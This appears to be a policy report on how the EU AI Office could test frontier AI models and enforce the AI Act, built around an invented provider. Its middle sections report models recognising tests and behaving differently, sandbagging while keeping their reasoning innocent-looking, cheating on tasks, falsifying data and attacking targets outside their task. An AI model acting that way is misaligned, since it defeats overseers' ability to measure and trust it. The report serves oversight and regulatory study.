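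The Office could make a cheaper comparison by giving Corvane's previous model the same tasks, tools and budget. It would have to put equal effort into eliciting both models' capabilities, or the newer one might score higher only because the testers had spent longer on it.

The Office should also include a good open-weight model. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If criminals could download a model as good as Corvane's at attacking water utilities, better safeguards at Corvane would protect the utilities less. Corvane would still have to reduce the risk from its own model.

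### Testing the safeguards

Results from a model without safeguards, such as AISI's in September and December, don't show whether a customer could misuse the public version.

The Office would therefore need a second set of tests, in which testers with ordinary accounts try to get the version of the model on sale to help with the attack. These tests are much quicker to run than full attacks because a refusal takes seconds. The Office could easily make 300 attempts, but 300 variations of the same trick would provide little more evidence than one attempt.

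The evaluation should use automated tools as well as human testers to look for weaknesses. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could get around the best defences. Testing Corvane's safeguards with only a few handwritten requests would probably make them look better than they are.

If a safeguard fails, the testers should check how much help the model gives. Some methods of getting around a refusal also make a model less capable, so its answer to a dangerous question may still be useless. The testers could have the public version attempt the whole simulated attack and compare its success rate with that of the version without safeguards.

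The Commission can switch off a provider's logs. If Corvane uses its logs to find and block criminal customers, switching them off for the whole evaluation would disable one of the safeguards being tested. The Commission would do better to switch them off while it measures the model's ability and leave them on while it tests the safeguards.

### The report

No rule specifies what the report must contain or requires the Office to publish one. AISI usually publishes a short summary and a longer technical report. Its report on the September test of GPT-6 Astra is 32 pages long.

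For Corvane, the central finding might read as follows, with invented results:

> Without safeguards or human help, the model took control of the simulated pumps in 9 of 30 runs (30%, with a plausible range of 17% to 48%). Corvane's previous model failed in all 30 runs. Testers tried 300 times to get the public version to help with the attack and failed each time. The simulated utilities had no security staff, so the results do not show whether the model could attack a well-guarded one.

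This would contradict Corvane's claim that its model needs an expert's help, but it would not show that customers can already attack waterworks, because the safeguards worked. The range of 17% to 48% is slightly too narrow, since runs on the same simulated utility tend to have similar results.

The full report should identify the exact version of the model, since AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within a month when AISI received a newer version. It should also list every run, including failed and interrupted ones, and describe the tools, the token limit and any departure from the original plan. AISI set a good example by disclosing that a configuration error had helped the Astra models, which lets readers take the error into account.

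The public version should leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack, though Corvane may need to see more. If the Commission later seeks a fine and mentions the test report in its preliminary findings, it must give Corvane a copy with confidential information removed. Corvane's engineers will then look for mistakes in the report, so the testers should keep complete records from the first day.

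## How far can the results be trusted?

A test that finds a danger is usually stronger evidence than one that finds none, because testers who find nothing may have used the model badly, or the model may have behaved better than usual. Measurements of how often a model does something fall between the two in strength, and they can change a lot with the wording of the task or the scoring rules.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, sort safety claims in a similar way. They are concerned with models that behave differently in tests, but their approach also works for other weaknesses. For the invented evaluation of Corvane's model, it might give:

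| Claim | How well a test could support it |
|---|---|
| The model can take over the simulated pumps | Well, once reviewers have checked the records |
| It succeeds in about 30% of attempts | Only for the tools, budget and utilities in the test |
| Customers can't get the public version to help | Weakly, since the testers may have missed a method |
| It would rarely attack a utility unasked | Weakly, and the opposite may be true if the model noticed the test |

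### Weak elicitation

A low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. The researchers, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests:

| Test | Subject | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
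| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge differed widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems, so these averages are rough. The gains also don't follow an obvious pattern. On medical questions, the models hardly improved with about 600 times the usual budget.

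Hacking is one of the areas where budgets matter most. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all 10 models in the study were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that models solved more hacking tasks with more money to spend, though some benefited much more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't seem to benefit, but its runs had a low spending cap, so this result doesn't show that a larger budget wouldn't help.

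Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and what feedback it receives. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25.2 points if they were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if they weren't. A criminal attacking a water utility can usually see whether the attack worked, so the Office should give Corvane's model the same feedback. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin might not find out about a mistake for weeks, so a test of that risk should give less feedback.

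The best remedy is to report results at several budgets, so that readers can see whether the success rate was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally got further with large budgets, so a small-budget test can understate how much more dangerous a new model is than its predecessor.

In a legal dispute, weak elicitation favours the provider because it makes a model look less capable than it is. If its tests find no problem, the Office could close the case, but it shouldn't declare the model safe. If the Office elicits a capability that the provider's own testers could not, this may also show that the provider did not use the state-of-the-art methods that Article 55 requires. That argument would be unfair if the Office had used a technique that was unknown when the provider ran its tests.

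### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, for example because the files look artificial or the task resembles a published exam. A model may then behave more carefully than usual, or take more risks because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models questions about transcripts of tests and real conversations to see whether they could tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. But the researchers measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the question on its own.

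Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found much higher rates a year later. At a very high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures come from different tests than the 2025 ones, so they don't show exactly how fast awareness has grown.

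A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal signals. It found them in about 26% of problems in a coding test and 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also says its Mythos 5 model did not always mention that it was aware of being tested.

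#### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. A model secretly misbehaved more often when OpenAI and Apollo suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. This suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

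OpenAI's own figures suggest that the models' stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the difference in their behavior. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra took about 57% fewer. Awareness that the models didn't mention could still account for some of the difference.

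Some evaluators no longer trust their own reassuring results. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra, because it was so often aware of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

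Vishwarupe and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how misleading a good test result can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs and a regulator would accept 10%. If the model misbehaves 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%, well over the limit. More test runs would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

#### Two tests, opposite answers

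OpenAI and AISI both tested whether models would attack systems outside their task, and got opposite results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model goes beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completes an attack on an outside software project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI cites its result as evidence that Astra is its most aligned model, but by AISI's measure Astra is several times worse than its predecessor. Both results could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's testers appear to have planted a tempting target next to the permitted one, while AISI simulated the whole internet. Astra also reasoned about the tests themselves, often considering whether the task in OpenAI's test was deliberately impossible and sometimes spotting mistakes in AISI's simulation.

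AISI's earlier results, which OpenAI published with the model, also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% that AISI later published, so the two reports may count different actions or use different scenarios.

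The Office should therefore not conclude from a single test that a model does or doesn't tend to attack outside systems. Either finding would be much stronger if it held across several kinds of task and several wordings.

#### What can testers do about it?

Evaluators can build tests from real work, since these seem harder for models to recognise as tests. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, far less often than in Apollo's artificial scenarios. But the replays were not fully convincing. When another model had to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had been guessing.

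Testers with access to a model's internal workings can also try to suppress its awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal signals. After the adjustment, the model behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method might work less well on a model that had learned to recognise tests on its own.

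If the Office finds misbehaviour, the provider may argue that the model detected the simulation and would never behave that way in a real environment. The provider would also have to show that its model can reliably distinguish the two, because in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked real targets.

### Deliberate underperformance

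A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers often look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers.

That reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform without getting caught. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it shows that Astra can do this, not that it tends to. Overall, OpenAI found Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

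If Corvane's model can hide deliberate failure, the Office can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the model performed as well as it could. Besides fine-tuning the model, the Office could compare the result with the model's performance for paying customers, or look for odd patterns, such as success on hard tasks but failure on easier ones of the same kind.

METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't settle this with traditional pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

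Suspected sandbagging would rarely be enough for a legal finding, because the Commission would have to prove that the model has an ability nobody has seen it use. The Office could keep investigating, but it would need a successful run or records from the provider as proof.

### Scoring

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. METR expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by finding hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore depended on what METR did with those runs:

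| If METR counts cheating as | Time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither success nor failure | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

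All three ways of counting cheating have drawbacks. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but using OpenAI's scores made the conclusion less independent of the company. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

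Besides fixing its scoring rules in advance, the Office should report the results under other reasonable rules, because a finding that holds under only one rule would be easy to attack in court. If Corvane's model takes over the pumps in 9 of 30 runs and two of those successes are disputed, excluding them lowers the rate from 30% to 23%, but the other seven still show that the model can do it.

### Faulty and outdated tests

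A test can also be wrong in ways that have little to do with the model. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions during training.

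OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation of the test. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while experienced software engineers found 249. Some tasks rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete solutions.

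The two kinds of fault do not simply cancel out. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but even by the lower count of faults, at most 73% were sound. The models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because the checks were too weak or because they had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

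Even a sound test can become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, an ability the old test could not have revealed.

The Office should confirm that a correct solution to each task passes and that a deliberately bad one fails. It should also write some tasks that have never been public. But secret tasks are harder for outsiders to check, so a fault may go unnoticed until the provider's engineers see the results.

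A faulty test harms the Office's legal case most when it makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose the Office said Corvane's model had stayed within its permitted limits in only 60% of tasks, and Corvane then showed that a quarter of the tasks could not be solved within those limits. The Office might have to repeat the whole evaluation. A finding based on one well-documented attack would be less vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

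### Which version did the Office test?

A test result applies to one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards, and providers often change all three. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra before release. OpenAI described that version as representative, which is probably true, but Apollo could hardly check this as an outsider with three days of access.

After releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI revised its own report on three dates within the month. On 22 September it corrected the results of a medical test that it had set up wrongly, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. On 29 September it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The underlying model may not have changed much, but by testing a chatbot, evaluators would learn little about an agent that works unsupervised all day.

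New models also arrive faster than a thorough evaluation can finish. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI released its next flagship, Astra, 10 weeks later. If the Office had begun a four-month evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it would have finished in November, two months after Astra came out. By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, but those versions may behave quite differently. A test of a version from March is therefore weak evidence of how a version from October behaves.

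Some results last longer than others:

| Result | How long it remains useful |
|---|---|
| The provider broke its duties on a particular date | Indefinitely, because later changes don't undo the breach |
| The model can carry out an attack without safeguards | As long as anyone can use the same weights |
| The model rarely misbehaves on its own | Until new training, tools or instructions might change its behaviour |
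| The safeguards stop misuse | Until someone finds a new way around them or the provider changes them |

To establish what it tested, the Office could record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. The code changes if even one weight changes. If the files stay with the provider, the Office would need to watch the calculation or verify it in some other way. It should also record the filters and instructions used with the model, which the hash does not cover.

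After an update, the Office could repeat a small part of the test. For Corvane's model, 10 new attacks might be enough to show that the ability remained, but showing that it was gone would take many more runs.

### No law defines a dangerous score

Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether a model is too dangerous, because Article 55 doesn't define an unacceptable result. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP only determines which models have the stricter duties, and the Commission's examples of systemic risk, which Help Net Security lists, don't include numbers.

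Under the Code of Practice, providers set their own limits. Judgements about leading models have so far taken quite different forms:

| Model | Threshold or comparison | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without step-by-step human guidance | OpenAI says the model meets it, and released it with stronger protections |
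| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement | METR believes the model does not meet it, though it had no robust measurement |
| Claude Opus 5 | The risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic says the new model is no more capable overall and has no new concerning traits |

OpenAI's hacking threshold describes an ability using words like "many" and "well-protected", which evaluators could easily interpret differently. OpenAI also released the model even though it met the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relies partly on comparing Opus 5 with an earlier model, Fable 5. This takes less work than a full assessment and makes sense if Fable 5 was safe, but if Anthropic underestimated the risk from Fable 5, the mistake carries over to its assessment of Opus 5.

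The easiest legal case would be against a provider that had broken its own promise. If Corvane's framework says it won't release a model that can attack a water utility without an expert's help, one verified attack may be enough to show that it broke that commitment. But this gives providers a reason to set vague or generous thresholds, because a company that promises less would be harder to catch, even if its model is more dangerous. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it has made no such commitment under it.

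The Office should therefore also judge whether a provider's threshold is reasonable. Until the Commission explains how it would do this, a provider can argue that it could not have known what result would count against it. That argument is strongest for borderline results and much less convincing for a model that anyone can use to shut down a city's water supply.

### Are the tests good enough for sanctions?

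The results warrant caution. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, couldn't produce a robust figure for a leading model, and OpenAI recommended a coding test and later found that almost a third of it was broken. The European Commission is still asking experts how embedded evaluations should work. A large fine based on a faulty test would harm the company and make courts more sceptical of later cases.

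Regulators often act on imperfect measurements. German police subtract 3 km/h from most speed-camera readings below 100 km/h before issuing a fine, to allow for measurement error. The Commission could similarly act only when a result remains serious under the reasonable assumptions most favourable to the provider. The comparison is only partial, because providers have no equivalent of a known speed limit.

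Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel. The company admitted in 2015 that software in the cars had recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Measurements on the road had shown much higher emissions. Regulators continued to use tests, but also compared different ones and questioned the company. An AI model is harder to investigate because it may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no responsible engineer or line of code to find.

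The Office can also compare its test results with other evidence, such as company records it may already have from replies to its information requests. Logs can be particularly valuable. According to Fortune (2026), reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened in the attack on Hugging Face. But future logs may be less useful if models write down less of their reasoning.

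Suppose Corvane's logs show that its engineers saw the model take over a simulated utility in March, but the company left this out of its May report to the Office. The Office then confirms in its own test that the model on sale can do the same. Corvane could dispute the exact success rate, but this would hardly matter, because the documents show what the company knew and the test shows that the danger was real.

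Testing is therefore mature enough to support some findings but not others. Current tests can support a finding that a model has a dangerous ability its provider denied, or that the provider's own testing was inadequate. They are a poor basis for punishing a company because its model scored slightly worse than a competitor's, or because the model might misbehave in situations that nobody has observed. Providers shouldn't be able to rely on them too heavily either. If Corvane's model passed a short test that it probably recognised, Corvane would have little reason to call the model safe.

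## What can follow from an evaluation?

An evaluation has no legal effect of its own, but if it reveals a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to fix it, make the provider's promises binding, remove the model from the EU market or impose a fine. Only a fine requires formal proceedings, so the Commission can test a model, and even request its withdrawal, before opening them.

### Requests for measures

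The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure, "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of every provider and the duty of most non-EU providers to appoint a representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
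- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Only the second kind requires an evaluation, so the Commission can't use it until the Office has evaluated the model, however alarming the company's own documents are. It can't use the first kind instead, because that doesn't cover the stricter duties in Article 55. For example, if Corvane kept its model's weights on a badly protected server, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but would apparently need an evaluation before it could request better security.

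The third kind of measure, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, is the harshest, yet Article 93 sets no further condition for it. Read literally, the article lets the Commission take a model it has not evaluated off the market but not ask the provider for a better filter. A court would probably correct this by applying the principle of proportionality, asking for strong evidence and checking whether a milder measure would have worked.

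The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Velora, the invented company with the faulty Polish summaries, might only have to correct its documentation. Corvane's case is harder because its model took over the simulated pumps in 9 of 30 runs, but only without its safeguards. The Commission could reasonably ask Corvane to protect the weights better and watch for attempts to get around the safeguards. Withdrawing the model would be hard to justify unless the safeguards failed too.

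A recall also works badly for open-weight models, because the provider can't delete copies that others have downloaded. The provider can switch off a closed model that runs on its own servers, but a hospital or bank may have built a product on the model and would lose that product overnight. The Commission could reduce the damage by giving customers time to switch.

### Binding commitments

If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

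Corvane might promise to block work on industrial control software for everyone except verified security firms, and to let outsiders test the block every three months. The Commission would get a quick result and Corvane would avoid a fine. The Commission can legally accept commitments without an evaluation, but then it might not know whether the promise is good enough.

The consequences are less clear if Corvane breaks its promise. The Commission can reopen proceedings, but breaking a commitment is not on the list of conduct it can fine. By contrast, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, expressly allows the Office to fine companies that break binding commitments about AI systems. Corvane could argue that the difference is deliberate. The Commission would then have to prove the original infringement, perhaps years later, so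 it should keep its evidence even after a settlement.

### Formal proceedings

When the Commission opens proceedings, it is considering a fine but has not found that the provider did anything wrong. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum level of suspicion for opening a case and no deadline for finishing one. A case would go through these stages:

1. The Commission opens proceedings, before or after an evaluation.
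2. If it still believes a fine may be justified, it sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider can ask to see the file, and has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case by decision.

The provider's reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. That is about the length of a short book, so the provider should have enough room to dispute a test in detail. The deadline is more restrictive than the page limit. The provider can ask for an extension before the deadline, with reasons, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

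The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, it relied on misleading information or the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly. Since providers update their models frequently, the second reason could arise often.

### Emergency measures

Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can also order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

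If Corvane planned to release a version without safeguards next Monday, and its records showed that it had never assessed the risk to water supplies, both conditions would probably be met. A high score in a hacking test would not be enough on its own, because it is evidence of a danger but not necessarily of an infringement.

This power may be vulnerable in court. Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and the AI Act authorises the Commission only to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that a temporary ban goes well beyond such arrangements. By contrast, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms, explicitly provides for interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only adds a faster procedure with stricter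 conditions.

The list of conduct that the Commission can fine doesn't include ignoring an interim measure either, so in an emergency the Commission should request a restriction under Article 93 at the same time.

### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
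- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The ceiling for all four is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refused access and unanswered requests, and some press reports mention 7%. Both percentages are in the Act, but they belong to Article 99, which covers different conduct. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out the tiers side by side, and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces the rule on prohibited practices:

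| Ceiling, whichever is higher | Article | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 7% or €35 million | 99(3) | AI practices that the Act bans |
| 3% or €15 million | 101 | Providers of general-purpose models, including those that refuse access |
| 1% or €7.5 million | 99(5) | Misleading information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems |

The correction matters because a lower maximum fine for refusing access would give companies that expect to fail a test a reason to refuse. Some of that incentive remains even at 3%, since the Commission can't request risk-reducing measures under Article 93 without an evaluation. But a provider that refused access would risk being asked to restrict or withdraw the model, and the Commission can request that without an evaluation.

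For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or 3% of turnover. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum is the fixed amount of €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The fixed amount is higher than 3% for any company with a turnover below €500 million. If Velora had a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine would exceed its turnover for the year. Article 99 applies the lower of the two amounts to smaller companies, but Article 101 does not.

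These are maximums. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice.

Article 101 also refers to a "periodic penalty payment", a fine that grows each day until a company complies, but does not clearly give the Commission power to impose one. The Omnibus does give it that power for AI systems, at up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It also lets officials inspect a company's premises in the EU. If a provider refused access to its model, the Office might therefore make more progress by investigating the provider's own chatbot, but it would need reason to suspect that the chatbot broke the rules for AI systems.

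#### Old infringements

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for access or information, an invitation to a dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

A company could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything it did before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. Providers already had duties before that date, but EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. This argument could matter in the proceedings reportedly planned against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the best-known incidents happened in July or earlier. It would not protect a company whose risk assessment was still inadequate in August.

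### The right to be heard

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the rule that gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under Article 18, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. They must give the company at least 10 working days to comment before they act. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

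| Decision | What the Commission has to show | Minimum time to comment |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | A ground under Article 92, and reasons for the access requested | Arguably 10 working days |
| Measures to comply | That they are necessary and appropriate | 10 working days |
| Measures to reduce a risk | The same, plus a serious and substantiated concern based on an evaluation | 10 working days |
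| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | That it is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days |
| Interim measures | Urgency and an apparent infringement | 10 working days, or afterwards if there is no time |
| Fine | Conduct listed in Article 101, and intent or negligence | 21 days |

Ten working days are usually two weeks, so a provider gets less time to argue against losing its whole EU market than against a fine.

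The first row is uncertain. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", which seems to include a decision requesting access. If so, a provider can object to the terms before it has to comply, though AI & Partners complained that it could not. The Commission might reply that Article 92 has its own procedure, including the optional dialogue. Giving the provider the 10 days would be safer, unless the delay would let it tamper with the model.

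### Can the provider see the test?

The provider can't see the file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document cited in the findings, almost certainly including the test report, with confidential information removed.

The full file is normally available only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The provider hires them and gives the Commission their names, but they can't be employees of the provider or tell the provider what they read. If they join the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they and the provider must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

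The regulation also excludes the Commission's "internal documents", without explaining whether they include the tasks, scoring rules and transcripts of a test run by the Office's own staff. The Commission would struggle to justify relying on 9 successful attacks while refusing to show anyone the records. It would have a better argument for withholding an early draft of a task it never used. Access to results that might help the provider is more important. In competition cases, the EU courts require the Commission to disclose evidence that could help the company as well as evidence against it, and a court would probably apply the same rule to a failed run that the Office left out of its report.

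### Can it repeat the test?

The regulation gives the provider no right to a second test or to an expert whom both sides accept, but the provider can run its own test and send in the results. If Corvane had the tasks, it could repeat 30 runs within a few days and check whether the model took over the pumps.

Secret tasks make this difficult. Suppose only Corvane's outside experts may see them. If they run the tasks on Corvane's servers, the tasks could end up in Corvane's logs, which would break the experts' promise of secrecy. They would need an isolated copy of the model that Corvane can't watch, as the Office did during its own evaluation. The Commission can set the technical terms of disclosure, so it could provide an environment for this, and a fair procedure may well require one.

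Corvane would also need to keep the exact version that the Office tested. A better result from a newer version would show that the newer version is safer, not that the Office was wrong.

### What would Corvane have to disprove?

Article 101 contains no rule on the burden of proof. In EU competition cases, which also end in large fines, the Commission has to prove the infringement and the company gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt. The courts would probably take the same approach here, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the presumption of innocence. Corvane could therefore win without proving that its model is safe, by showing that the test does not support the Commission's conclusion, for example because a task was faulty or the testers used the wrong version of the model.

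To impose a fine, the Commission also has to prove intent or negligence. In Corvane's case, two researchers wrote tools in a weekend that revealed the model's ability, which suggests that a careful company would have found it too. If the Office had needed a new technique and four months of work, negligence would be much harder to prove.

The standard for requesting measures is lower than the standard for a fine. A "serious and substantiated concern" does not require certainty that the model will cause harm, so the same test result could justify a request for better safeguards but be too weak to support a fine.

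### Review by the courts

A provider can challenge a binding decision before the EU's General Court, usually within about two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of a fine, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase it.

In the *Tetra Laval* merger case in 2005, the Court of Justice held that even when the Commission makes a complex economic assessment, judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. Judges would probably scrutinize evidence from testing an AI model in a similar way, though they would not run the model themselves.

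In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position. The Commission argued that it did not need an economic test to prove its case, but it had run one anyway and relied on it. The General Court found serious errors in the analysis and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. So the Commission should be careful about adding a weak test to a case it could prove with documents, because the test might become the easiest part to attack.

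### How long would it take?

The nearest precedent is the DSA, which the Commission also enforces directly against large technology companies. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first to do so was against X, Elon Musk's social network:

| Date | Step | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|
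| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings | – |
| 12 July 2024 | It sends preliminary findings | Almost 7 months |
| 5 December 2025 | It fines X €120 million | Almost 2 years |

At the same pace, a case the Commission opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. By then, the model would probably be obsolete.

A case based on a model evaluation could easily take longer than the one against X. The fine against X concerned its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, which the Commission could examine without laboratory tests. The part of the case about illegal content was harder to assess and was still open when the Commission imposed the fine. The AI Office also has a smaller staff than the DSA team, according to Christoph. A refusal to give access to a model would be much quicker to prove.

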